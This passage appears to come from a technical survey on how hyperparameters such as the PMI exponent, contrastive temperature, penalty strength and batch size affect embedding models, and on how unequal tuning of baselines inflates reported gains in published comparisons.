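At p = 1, the largest dimension almost entirely determines the similarity score, so the two words look nearly identical. The textbook value is justified because it preserves the dot products between the rows of the best compressed version of the table. But reproducing the table is a different aim from matching people's judgements of similarity. Levy and colleagues point out that p = 0.5 divides the singular values evenly between words and contexts, much as SGNS treats the two alike, but they concede that the theoretical reason it works better is unclear.

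The exponent p also affects how many dimensions the vectors should have. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) proves a bound on the error of embeddings made by factorisation, in which too few dimensions discard signal and too many let in noise. The term for lost signal includes each discarded dimension's singular value raised to the power 4p. A dimension with singular value 10 therefore contributes 10,000 times as much as one with singular value 1 at p = 1, but only 100 times as much at p = 0.5. Dimensions with small singular values matter relatively more at p = 0.5, so a vector size tuned for one exponent may be wrong for the other.

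### Temperature

A contrastive loss of the kind SimCSE uses compares the similarity s₊ of a matching pair with the similarities s₁, s₂, … of the negatives:

loss = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)]

The derivative of the contrastive loss with respect to sⱼ, the similarity of negative j, is Pⱼ/τ, where τ is the temperature and Pⱼ is negative j's share of the sum in the denominator. Dividing the derivative for one negative by the derivative for another cancels the shared denominator and the factor 1/τ. The first negative's weight relative to the second is therefore exp((s₁ − s₂)/τ), which is exp(0.6/τ) for similarities of 0.8 and 0.2.

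| τ | Weight of the nearer negative relative to the farther one |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 160,000 |
| 0.1 | 403 |
| 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1.8 |

At a temperature of 0.05, training barely moves the farther negative, whereas at 1 it pushes both negatives away with similar force, even though the farther one is already easy to tell from the positive.

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) examines both extremes of the temperature τ. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and a network trained on that limit learned nothing useful. As τ grows without bound, all negatives count equally, which gave much worse results than an ordinary temperature. Between these extremes, the paper describes a trade-off. A low temperature spreads the vectors evenly, which makes images easier to tell apart, but it also pushes apart images of the same kind of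 object. The networks trained without labels, so the only match for a photograph was an altered copy of itself, and the nearest negative to a picture of a cat was often another cat.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average similarity between images of the same class rose from 0.10 at τ = 0.07 to 0.34 at τ = 1, while the vectors became less evenly spread. Classification accuracy was 51.8 per cent at 0.07, 56.4 at 0.3 and 48.3 at 1.

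Wang and Liu also tested the mechanism directly by applying the loss that weights all negatives equally to only the 4,095 nearest negatives. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 39.3 to 55.7 per cent, so concentrating on near negatives accounts for most of the benefit of a good temperature. When they restricted the ordinary loss to near negatives in the same way, the best of the four temperatures in their main comparison moved from 0.3 to 0.7, so the right temperature depends on how the negatives are chosen.

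A high temperature also limits how strongly a model can favour a match, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. At τ = 1, a match can have at most e², or 7.4, times the weight of a negative, so against 100 negatives its probability can't exceed 7 per cent, however good the vectors are. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) presents a theory in which temperature doesn't change the probabilities that training converges to, only how far apart the similarities must be to reach them. Making a match ten times as likely as a negative takes a gap of 0.12 at τ = 0.05, but 2.30 at τ = 1, which is more than the cosine's whole range of 2. The theory is therefore compatible with temperature having large effects in practice.

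The trade-off between even spread and tolerance doesn't explain every case. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) trained a small image model on CIFAR-100 with a loss that uses class labels, so that two images of the same class count as a match. Because this loss doesn't push those images apart, a low temperature should have done less harm. Instead, accuracy climbed steadily from 24.0 per cent at τ = 0.05 to 33.9 per cent at τ = 1, the highest temperature tested. The paper's interpretation is that a low temperature squeezed the classes into too few dimensions. A measure of the dimensions in use doubled over the same range, but this is a correlation, and no one has derived it from the loss.

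### Penalties and vector size

A penalty on large vectors adds λ times their squared length to the loss. Its best strength depends on how often an item appears, because the penalty shrinks the vectors of rare items more. Suppose an item is seen n times, each time with a target of 1 for one entry v of its vector. Minimising n(v − 1)² + λv² gives v = n/(n + λ). With λ = 10, the entry is 0.50 for an item seen 10 times and 0.99 for an item seen 1,000 times.

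Some programs multiply each item's penalty by n, often as a side effect of applying it every time the item comes up in training. The solution is then 1/(1 + λ) for both items, and λ = 10 shrinks both to 0.09. A λ that works well under the first scheme can therefore work very badly under the second.

Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, describe a real case with one more setting. iALS, a method from 2008, gives every user and item a vector and trains their dot products towards 1 for observed pairs and, with a smaller weight α₀, towards 0 for all pairs. The program multiplies a user's penalty by (items the user chose + α₀ × all items)^ν, where ν = 0 switches the scaling off and ν = 1 makes the penalty proportional to the sum in brackets. On MovieLens 20M, a dataset of film ratings, the average user has 73 films out of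 20,108. With α₀ = 0.1 and ν = 1, the multiplier for that user is 2,084, so the chosen λ of 0.003 acts like a λ of 6.3 without scaling. Lowering α₀ alone to 0.02 would cut that effective penalty to 1.4, so someone tuning only α₀ would unintentionally change the penalty too.

It is less clear how strongly the penalty should grow with frequency. Rendle and colleagues got their best results with ν = 1 but found this surprising, because in a probabilistic reading the penalty expresses a belief held before seeing the data. *Augmenting and Tuning Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Bamler, Salehi and Mandt, 2019) offers a Bayesian reason for the penalty to grow with frequency. For a squared penalty, its formula sets 1/λ to the squared estimate plus its variance, averaged over a vector's entries. If a rare entity's entries are estimated at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the best λ is 1/1.25, or 0.8.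 For a common entity with the same estimates but a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 1/0.26, or 3.8.

Common entities should therefore get a stronger penalty. But when Bamler and colleagues fitted a separate λ for every entity in FB15K, they found that scaling the penalty in proportion to frequency penalises common entities too much and rare ones too little. Most entities in FB15K are rare, with 88 per cent appearing fewer than 100 times in the training data. Bamler and colleagues leave the exact relationship between frequency and penalty to future theory.

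Longer vectors make the penalty more important. With 64 numbers, a MovieLens user's vector generally can't reproduce 73 choices exactly. With 2,048 numbers it can do so in infinitely many ways, many of which fit noise in the data, and the penalty and α₀ determine which one the model learns. Rendle and colleagues usually found that longer vectors were better if the penalty was right, and they warn that a penalty found with short vectors may not suit long ones. Without the scaling, quality stopped improving at a certain vector size, but with ν = 1 it kept improving as vectors grew longer. A researcher who tested vector size at a fixed, badly chosen penalty could easily conclude that short vectors were enough.

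### Learning rate and batch size

When the batch size changes, the learning rate has to change too, because each training step moves the vectors by the learning rate times the average gradient of the batch. Eight batches of 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.001 move a vector by about 0.008 times the average gradient. One batch of 8,000 covers the same data in a single step, so the learning rate must rise to 0.008 to move the vector as far. Another common rule multiplies the learning rate by the square root of 8, about 2.8, to keep the random variation of the updates the same.

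Neither rule holds for embeddings of rare ids. *CowClip* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements, where embeddings of user and product ids make up 99.9 per cent of the parameters. An id that occurs once in 100,000 examples appears in 1.0 per cent of batches of 1,000 and in 7.7 per cent of batches of 8,000. Training with the larger batches takes an eighth as many steps, but each step is nearly eight times as likely to include the id, so its vector gets about as many updates as before. Its learning rate should therefore stay the same, while the rate for common ids should rise.

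The argument holds only for optimisers like Adam, which rescale gradients so that each update is about as large as the learning rate. Zheng and colleagues state it more generally, but plain gradient descent averages gradients over the batch, so a larger batch already shrinks a rare id's gradient.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports the idea that rare ids play a role. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that a model scores a random click above a random non-click. On Criteo, a public dataset of advertising clicks, increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 8,000 with no other change lowered AUC by 3.21 points from 80.76. With either scaling rule, AUC still fell by about 0.2 points. When they kept only the three most common ids in each field and merged the rest into one, AUC fell by just 0.01 points with either rule.

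The penalty has to change as well. For a batch four times as large, one of their rules keeps the embeddings' learning rate fixed and multiplies the penalty by 16. One factor of four comes from how often rare ids appear. They added the other after finding that the models overfitted, since larger batches mean fewer training steps, so the penalty is applied fewer times.

Batch size can change the loss function. *Simple and Effective Balance of Contrastive Losses* (Sors, Sampaio de Rezende and colleagues, 2021) examined a loss that averages over all pairs of images in a batch. With two images per class, a batch of b images has b matching pairs and b² − 2b non-matching pairs, counting each pair in both orders. The matching pairs' share of the average is therefore 1/(b − 1), which is 3.2 per cent at b = 32 and 0.2 per cent at b = 512. When Sors and colleagues tuned the weights of the two kinds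 of pair on a set of handwritten characters, several batch sizes reached almost the same best score. With the plain average, only a batch of 128 could reach its best configuration. An experimenter using that average would have attributed to batch size a gain that came from the balance between the two kinds of pair.

### Why the best values differ between datasets and tasks

Several of these formulas contain counts from the data, so the same value has different effects on different datasets. In iALS, α₀ weights the part of the loss that covers every possible user-item pair, while the other part covers only observed pairs. The table gives the α₀ values that Rendle and colleagues chose for four datasets. The last column, calculated from their dataset sizes, is the total weight of all pairs relative to that of the observed pairs.

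| Dataset | Pairs observed | Best α₀ | Relative weight of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 4.5% | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| MovieLens 20M (films) | 0.36% | 0.1 | 27 |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.26% | 0.007 | 2.7 |
| Million Song Data (music) | 0.14% | 0.02 | 14 |

Copying 0.3 from MovieLens 1M to the song data would give all pairs 210 times the weight of the observed ones, instead of 14 times. Density explains only part of the 43-fold variation in the best α₀, because the relative weight still varies by a factor of 10, and the best α₀ was smaller for Pinterest than for the sparser song data. Vector sizes and test procedures also differed between the datasets.

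The shape of the frequency distribution probably matters too. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that the same exponent, window and subsampling threshold worked best on two music datasets with very similar distributions. A shop's sales data, where popular and unpopular items were closer in frequency, needed a different exponent and threshold. The researchers call the link possible, but four datasets are too few to establish it.

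The task can change the best value even when the data stay the same. Adding each word's context vector to its word vector has this effect, and the algebra shows how. For two words x and y,

(wₓ + cₓ)·(w_y + c_y) = wₓ·w_y + cₓ·c_y + wₓ·c_y + cₓ·w_y

The first two terms are high for words that appear in similar contexts, like "coffee" and "tea". The last two are high for words that appear near each other, like "coffee" and "cup". As expected from the formula, Levy and colleagues found that the addition helped SGNS on a test of relatedness but lowered its best score on SimLex-999, a test of strict similarity, by 2.3 points.

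Shifting the raw association table by log k also had mixed results, adding 4.9 points on relatedness but losing 9.2 on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". Levy and colleagues conjecture that such analogies depend on contexts like "the". Those words occur near everything, so their associations are weak and a shift would erase them early. If the conjecture is right, this could explain the loss.

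The effect of temperature also depends on how the vectors are used. In *Learning by Shifting* (2026), a study of time series, temperatures from 0.1 to 1 changed the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the vectors by less than half a point, while higher temperatures improved nearest-neighbour search. The paper attributes this to low temperatures distorting the wider neighbourhood of each vector. *TractoGraphVLM* (2026), which matches bundles of brain fibres with text, found that lowering the temperature from 0.07 to 0.04 did not harm classification but significantly worsened retrieval. In *Turning Generators into Retrievers* (2026), which finds places from written descriptions, a fixed temperature of 0.03 worked best, and learning the temperature during training gave a worse result.

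## How unequal is tuning in published comparisons, and how large a false gain can it create?

Researchers who propose a new embedding method have to tune it until it works, but they rarely tune the baselines as carefully because published settings already exist. Unequal tuning takes several forms, and one paper can contain more than one.

| What differs | How the new method gains an advantage |
|---|---|
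| Search | Researchers tune the new method and run the baseline at its default settings. |
| Origin of the score | They copy the baseline's score from an older paper, whose authors may have searched less or prepared the data differently. |
| Search space | They try vector sizes from 64 to 512 for the new method and only 64 for the baseline. |
| Training length | They train the new method for 200 epochs and the baseline for Gensim's default of five. |
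| Data for choosing settings | They choose the new method's settings on the test data and the baseline's on validation data. |
| Hidden settings | They tune the new method's sampling exponent and leave the baseline's at 0.75, without thinking of it as a setting. |

Hidden settings include choices about the data. In recommendation, for instance, researchers decide how many ratings a user needs to stay in the dataset. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats such preprocessing choices as hyperparameters.

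### How much papers report about tuning

Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone’s a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, examined 21 papers proposing better recommendation algorithms, all published at five leading conferences in 2022. Only two of the 21 gave the search ranges, the search procedure and the final values for every model on every dataset. Six gave no information about the baselines' hyperparameters. Seven listed some of the baselines' values but not where they came from, and four used default values or those from the original papers. Four papers used one set of values for several datasets, although the best values usually differ between datasets.

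One of the papers used the same vector size for all models "for fair comparison". Shehzad and Jannach object that vector size is itself a hyperparameter, so fixing it can make a comparison less fair. The iALS results support their objection, since the best size there depended on the penalty, and a shared size can favor one model over another.

Twelve of the 21 papers linked to a repository, but two of the links led to nothing, and none of the other ten contained code for the baselines or the hyperparameter search.

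Language researchers reported little more. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large language-processing conference. About three quarters gave at least some of the best settings, but only 14 per cent described the search method, 10 per cent the number of trials and 8 per cent the ranges searched. In political science, an audit of 64 machine-learning papers published in three leading journals between 2016 and 2021 found that 13 fully described the hyperparameters and their tuning. Another 34 gave neither the final values nor how the researchers found them.

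The newest papers in these audits date from 2022, so reporting may have improved since. The audits also measure only what researchers wrote down. Shehzad and Jannach stress that researchers may have tuned carefully without reporting it, and they admit to similar omissions in their own earlier papers. The counts show that readers usually can't tell whether methods were tuned equally, but they can't be used to estimate how often tuning was unequal.

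### Tuned models against untuned ones

To measure how much an untuned baseline could distort a comparison, Shehzad and Jannach ran seven neural recommendation models on three datasets, with and without tuning. For the untuned runs, they picked hyperparameter values by hand, more or less arbitrarily, from ranges common in the literature. For the tuned runs, they used 10 to 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation. The table shows NDCG@10 for the best and worst models and for a rule that recommends the most popular items to everyone.

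| Dataset | Best tuned | Worst tuned | Best untuned | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.162 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Epinions (trust between users) | 0.149 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

On all three datasets, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. Researchers could therefore have tuned any one of the seven models, left the other six untuned, and reported a new state of the art on every dataset.

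The last column shows that every untuned model lost to the popularity rule on every dataset. A researcher who included that rule would probably notice that something was wrong with the baselines. The experiment therefore proves that any of these models can be made to win, but it overstates the advantage that a typical paper gives its new method.

Library defaults are usually much better than arbitrary values. Berling, Svahn and Said (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Defaults in Recommender System Evaluation*, compared the default settings of RecBole, a widely used recommendation library, with the best settings from a full grid search. The grids were small, with 5 to 100 combinations. These are the NDCG@10 scores on MovieLens 1M:

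| Model | Default | Best of grid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 0.2789 | 0.2865 | 2.7% |
| RecVAE | 0.2625 | 0.2633 | 0.3% |
| SGL | 0.2489 | 0.2555 | 2.7% |
| MultiVAE | 0.2404 | 0.2520 | 4.8% |
| ItemKNN | 0.2345 | 0.2391 | 2.0% |
| NeuMF | 0.1870 | 0.2266 | 21.2% |

Tuning improved NeuMF by 21 per cent here, while in Shehzad and Jannach's experiment, on a version of the same dataset, it raised the model's score from 0.021 to 0.277, a thirteenfold increase. An untuned model can therefore be anything from slightly worse than the tuned one to useless.

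With gains this small, tuning only one side would rarely reverse a ranking. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, only MultiVAE and SGL change order when the weaker model is tuned and the stronger one keeps its default settings, with tuned MultiVAE beating default SGL. But new methods are often compared with models that have similar scores. Dodge and colleagues noted in 2019 that the top models on GLUE, a set of language tasks, could differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, far less than a gain of 2 or 3 per cent from tuning.

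Researchers who tune their baselines may still search less than they think. Berling and colleagues found that RecBole stops a random or Bayesian search after 10 trials without improvement, a rule that its main documentation doesn't mention. For the models with 45 to 100 hyperparameter combinations, the searches typically ended after 10 to 12 trials. Two Bayesian searches for NeuMF with identical settings ended with scores of 0.2266 and 0.2199, and researchers could truthfully report either as the tuned result.

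### What search alone can add

How large a gain can come from extra trials, if the methods themselves don't differ? Suppose two methods are identical, and that the scores of random configurations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected best score after n independent trials is

E[best of n] = 30 + 2·mₙ

where mₙ is the expected largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for n = 5 and 2.25 for n = 50.

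| Trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 30.0 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |

If one of the methods gets 5 trials and the other 50, the second will appear better by 2.2 points on average when the scores have a standard deviation of 2. This false gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so it would be 5.4 points with a standard deviation of 5 and about half a point with 0.5. Each further trial adds less than the one before. With a standard deviation of 2, going from 5 trials to 20 adds 1.4 points, while going from 50 to 200 adds 1.0.

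The method with more trials will also win most of the time. The two searches produce 55 scores from the same distribution, each equally likely to be the highest. Since 50 of them belong to the method with more trials, it wins 10 out of 11 comparisons on average. This holds for any distribution in which ties are negligible, not just the normal.

Whatever the distribution of scores, each random trial has a 95 per cent chance of missing the best 5 per cent of configurations, so n trials include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40 per cent for 10 trials and 95 per cent for 60. In the example, the best 5 per cent are those scoring above 33.3. If only 1 per cent of configurations are good enough, 60 trials find one 45 per cent of the time. This matters for knowledge graph models, where Ruffinelli and colleagues found that very few configurations came close to the best.

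Real comparisons depart from these assumptions. Trials in a Bayesian or manual search are not independent, as they are in a random search. Real scores also level off near the best that a model can do, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit. With the shares of near-best runs that Wiemerslage and colleagues found, at least one of five random trials would come within one point of the top score 95 per cent of the time for LSTMs and 83 per cent for transformers, so 45 more trials would usually add less than a point.

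Assuming that both methods share one distribution isolates the effect of search. Two methods will usually have different means and spreads, and then the budget can determine which one wins even if both get the same number of trials.

### When the winner depends on the budget

Dodge and colleagues proposed a way to show this dependence without training any more models. Let V be the validation score of one random configuration and V*ₙ the best score among n of them. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, so for independent trials

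P(V*ₙ ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

The probability that the best score is exactly v is the probability that it is at most v minus the probability that it is below v. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected validation performance:

E[V*ₙ] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The true probabilities are unknown, but after a random search of B trials, the share of trials that scored v or less estimates P(V ≤ v). One search therefore gives the whole curve from n = 1 to n = B.

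Suppose three trials of method A scored 20, 30 and 34, and three trials of method B scored 29, 30 and 31. For A with n = 2, the best score is 20 with probability (1/3)², or 1/9. It is at most 30 with probability (2/3)², or 4/9, so it is exactly 30 with probability 3/9 and 34 with probability 5/9. The expected best score is (20 + 3 × 30 + 5 × 34)/9, or 31.1.

| Trials n | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
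| 1 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 31.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 30.7 |

Method B is better with one trial, and method A is better with two or more. The curves cross because A has a lower average but a wider spread, which helps when searching over several trials.

Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing when they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on classifying film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials. The network did better after that, with a best validation accuracy of 40.5 per cent against 39.8. But comparing the two by number of trials favours the network, because each of its trials took 39 seconds on a GPU, while one of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU. Ten trials of the network therefore take as long as 250 of logistic regression.

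Their next experiment compared embeddings under search budgets measured in time. The classifier, again trained on reviews, used either GloVe, which gives each word a single vector, or GloVe together with ELMo, a language model that computes a word's vector from its sentence. GloVe alone was best for budgets under two hours. Adding ELMo and keeping it fixed was best between about six hours and a day, and training ELMo further on the task was best at around ten days. An earlier paper had recommended keeping ELMo fixed, but Dodge and colleagues found this best only for the middle range of budgets.

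The curves can also be used to estimate how much tuning went into a published score. For SciTail, a dataset of science questions, an earlier paper had compared its new model, DGEM, with three baselines. Dodge and colleagues needed 2 random trials to match the simplest baseline's reported score in expectation, but 20 to match DGEM's. With a larger budget, all four models did substantially better than the paper had reported, and the three neural models scored close together. The difference in trials is some indirect evidence that DGEM had received more tuning than the simplest baseline. However, the earlier paper didn't report its search, which may have been done by hand, and the estimates depend on the ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose.

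The estimator itself has a flaw, which Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, identified. It treats the n trials as draws with replacement from the B observed scores, so it can count the same trial twice, and this makes the estimate too low on average for every n above 1. Averaging the best score over all sets of n different trials removes the bias. With the observed scores sorted from lowest to highest as V₍₁₎ to V₍B₎, the corrected estimate is

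Σⱼ [C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)] · V₍ⱼ₎

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For method A with n = 2, the three possible pairs have best scores of 30, 34 and 34, so the corrected estimate is 32.7 instead of 31.1.

The bias is large enough to change a conclusion. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, based on real document classifiers, the original estimator with 25 observed trials favoured a simple network over an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25, although the LSTM was better. They also found that 95 per cent confidence intervals computed by resampling the observed scores contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time at n = 20. A search of a few dozen trials therefore gives a poor estimate of the average result for a budget of the same size, and the right-hand end of a published curve is its least reliable part.

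A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins. As Dodge and colleagues point out, more tuning for that method could only strengthen the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the gain could come from the method, the budget or both.

### When the winner depends on the search space

Tuning can also be unequal when every method gets the same number of trials, because the results depend on the ranges searched. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* by repeating a well-known comparison of optimisers. They trained an image classifier, VGG16, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and compared Adam with non-adaptive methods, such as plain gradient descent, which don't rescale the gradients. When they ran a grid search over only the learning rate and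 left Adam's other settings at their defaults, the non-adaptive methods reached higher test accuracy, as in the original comparison. When the grid for Adam also included its ε setting, all the optimisers performed essentially equally well.

Tuning ε could close the gap because of how Adam scales its updates. Adam divides each update by √v + ε, where v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is much larger than √v, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves almost like gradient descent with momentum, one of its rivals. A thorough search that includes large values of ε therefore can't end up much worse than that rival's best score.

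The difference in the first experiment was statistically significant, and repeating the runs would only have confirmed it. A significance test measures how much results vary by chance under the chosen grid, not how they would change under a different one. Researchers also can't treat the grid as another source of random variation, because they don't draw their search spaces from a known distribution. Cooper and colleagues therefore used modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, instead of statistics. They imagine a demon that can run any searches within a fixed amount of computing time and show only the results it chooses. A comparison is deceptive if the demon could make it support both a conclusion and its opposite. They prove that one form of random search prevents this, though its conclusion could still be wrong.

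A good search space can make up for a smaller tuning budget. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) compared a list of five settings for NAdamW, a variant of Adam, with random search over a broad space. On most tasks in a standard benchmark, the list did as well as a random search with at least 15 trials, even though its designers built it without results from the task being tested. On two tasks, including click prediction on the Criteo data, it did no better than five random trials.

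On most tasks, five trials from a well-chosen list did about as well as fifteen from a broad range. A researcher's prior knowledge of a method therefore acts as extra tuning that nobody records. This usually favours the new method, which its inventors know best, but it can also favour an old one whose good settings are widely known. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, since counting trials leaves out the experience used to choose the ranges.

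### How much of the gain disappears on test data

So far, the gains from search have been gains on validation data, where part of a winning score is luck. Write each validation score as v = q + e, where q is the configuration's true quality and e is the luck of the random starting vectors and the particular validation examples. If both are normally distributed and the average score is 30, then a configuration with validation score v has an expected true quality of

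E[q | v] = 30 + ρ(v − 30), with ρ = Var(q)/Var(v)

In the earlier example, the scores have a standard deviation of 2. If luck has a standard deviation of 1, it accounts for a quarter of the variance, and ρ is 0.75. The best of 50 trials falls from 34.5 on validation data to an expected 33.4 on test data, and the best of 5 falls from 32.3 to 31.7. The false gain shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.6. The remaining 1.6 points arise because one method had ten times as many chances to find good settings, which a separate test set doesn't correct for.

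Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish two ways luck can mislead a search. Meta-overfitting is the difference between the chosen configuration's validation score and its test score. Overtuning occurs when a search moves on from a configuration that was actually better. Suppose a search starts from a default with a test score of 30, finds a configuration with a test score of 36, and then switches to one with a higher validation score, 37, but a test score of only 35. Meta-overfitting is 2 points and overtuning is 1 point. Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the search's largest improvement in test score over the default, here 6 points, which gives 0.17. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a configuration worse than the default.

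Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for the searches in seven public collections, mostly of models for tabular data. They left out the 38.5 per cent of searches that never improved the test score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by a number so close to zero would make the measure unstable. Of the remaining searches, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning and 70 per cent had a relative value below 0.1, but 10 per cent had a value above 1, which means they lost everything they had gained. These severe cases make up about 6 per cent of all searches. Together with the excluded searches, roughly 45 per cent of all searches either barely improved the test score or lost the whole improvement.

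In a more detailed analysis of one collection, the odds of overtuning rose with the number of trials and then levelled off. The odds were 47 per cent lower with 5,000 examples than with 500, and 38 per cent lower with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation set. Most embedding models use much larger datasets, so overtuning should usually be milder for them.

Small text encoders and language models show the same pattern. In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) ran 480 searches of 30 trials each. On a task with 8,980 validation examples, the chosen configuration scored 0.2 points lower on test data than on validation data, and overtuning averaged 0.04 points. With 1,257 validation examples, the figures were 0.9 and 0.28 points. The tasks also differed in other ways,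 but larger figures are expected with fewer validation examples because the sampling error is greater. At an accuracy of 70 per cent, it is 1.3 points for the smaller validation set and 0.5 points for the larger one.

It is less clear whether Bayesian searches overfit the validation data more than random ones. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish overfitting that comes from picking the best of many trials by luck from adaptive overfitting, in which a Bayesian search uses earlier scores to choose settings that fit the quirks of the validation data. Schneider and colleagues found that Bayesian searches overtuned slightly more often than random ones but by smaller amounts. In Agbaria's experiments, Bayesian searches overtuned by larger amounts in the later trials. Neither result suggests a loss big enough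 to cancel the advantage of a much longer search.

### Settings chosen on the test data

Choosing settings on the test data leaves no separate data to correct for lucky choices. This happens in well-known code, partly because some benchmark organisers keep the official test labels secret, so researchers use the public validation data both to choose settings and to report results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists the text encoder RoBERTa and the image models DeiT, BEiT and MAE among its examples.

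They measured the effect with 36,000 training runs. For each of eight models on each of five benchmarks, they ran 30 searches of 30 random configurations. In each search, they compared the configuration that scored best on validation data with the one that scored best on test data. The table gives the average inflation, which is how many percentage points higher the second configuration's test accuracy was. It also counts the models that overtook a better one when only their own configurations were selected on test data, and when those of all eight models were.

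| Benchmark | Inflation | Overtake if only they do it | Overtake if all do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

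Choosing a model's settings on the test data inflates its score by about as much as the one point that Levy and colleagues found for word vectors. This inflation was usually smaller than the variation between runs, but averaging over more runs doesn't remove it because it always raises the score. On RTE, for example, BERT came fifth with 67.9 per cent when every model's settings were chosen on validation data. Choosing only BERT's settings on the test data raised its score to 69.6 per cent, ahead of two models that had scored 68.4 and 68.5. When every model's settings were chosen on the test data, the scores rose by similar amounts and the order on RTE stayed the same.

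Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models overtook a better one under unequal treatment. Only 2 did so under equal treatment, and both were practically tied with their neighbours. These figures apply to random searches of 30 trials. Fregonara and colleagues expect that Bayesian or manual tuning could inflate scores more, because each new trial would build on what earlier trials had revealed about the test data.

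This form of inequality can also work against the new method. If the score copied from an older paper was obtained with settings chosen on the test data, a researcher who tunes properly on validation data starts a point or two behind, and a small but real improvement may look like a failure.

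## Do gains in word and knowledge graph embeddings survive equal tuning?

In 2014, *Don't count, predict!* by Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski compared word2vec with older methods that build word vectors from a table of counts, and word2vec won by a clear margin on many tests. A year later, Levy and colleagues repeated the comparison but let the older methods use word2vec's settings too. They had reason to expect a closer result, because word2vec's skip-gram model with negative sampling (SGNS) and the count-based methods both learn from which words occur near each other. SGNS also implicitly factorises almost the same table that the older methods compute directly.

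### Word2vec's settings in count-based methods

Levy and colleagues compared four methods, all trained on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. PPMI and SVD are count-based. PPMI uses the rows of the table of positive PMI scores as word vectors, and SVD compresses that table. The other two are SGNS and GloVe, a 2014 method that trains the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, plus a learned bias for each, to approximate the logarithm of the pair's count.

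Most of the design choices in word2vec and GloVe turned out to have a counterpart in the older methods:

| Setting | Counterpart in the count-based methods |
|---|---|
| Random window size | Count only the pairs inside the randomly drawn windows |
| Subsampling of frequent words | Discard the same share of occurrences before counting |
| Number of negatives k | Subtract log k from every PMI score |
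| Sampling exponent α | Raise the context counts to the power α when computing PMI |
| Adding context vectors to word vectors | Do the same with SVD's two sets of vectors |

The sampling exponent is the least obvious of these, since a method that only counts has no negatives to draw. Levy and colleagues put it into the definition of PMI instead:

PMI_α(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)·P_α(c))], where P_α(c) = #(c)^α / Σ #(c′)^α

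Suppose a text has only two contexts, one occurring 10,000 times and the other 16 times. Raising these counts to the power α = 0.75 gives 1,000 and 8, so the rare context's share rises from 0.16 to 0.79 per cent. Every PMI score for the rare context falls by 1.6, while scores for the common one hardly change.

Not every hyperparameter can be transferred to every method. GloVe does not use k or α because its learned biases have a similar effect, and Levy and colleagues did not add context vectors to PPMI, whose rows are mostly zeros. Their grid of 672 sets of vectors therefore has 432 for SVD, 144 for SGNS, 72 for PPMI and 24 for GloVe.

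### What tuning did to the ranking of word embeddings

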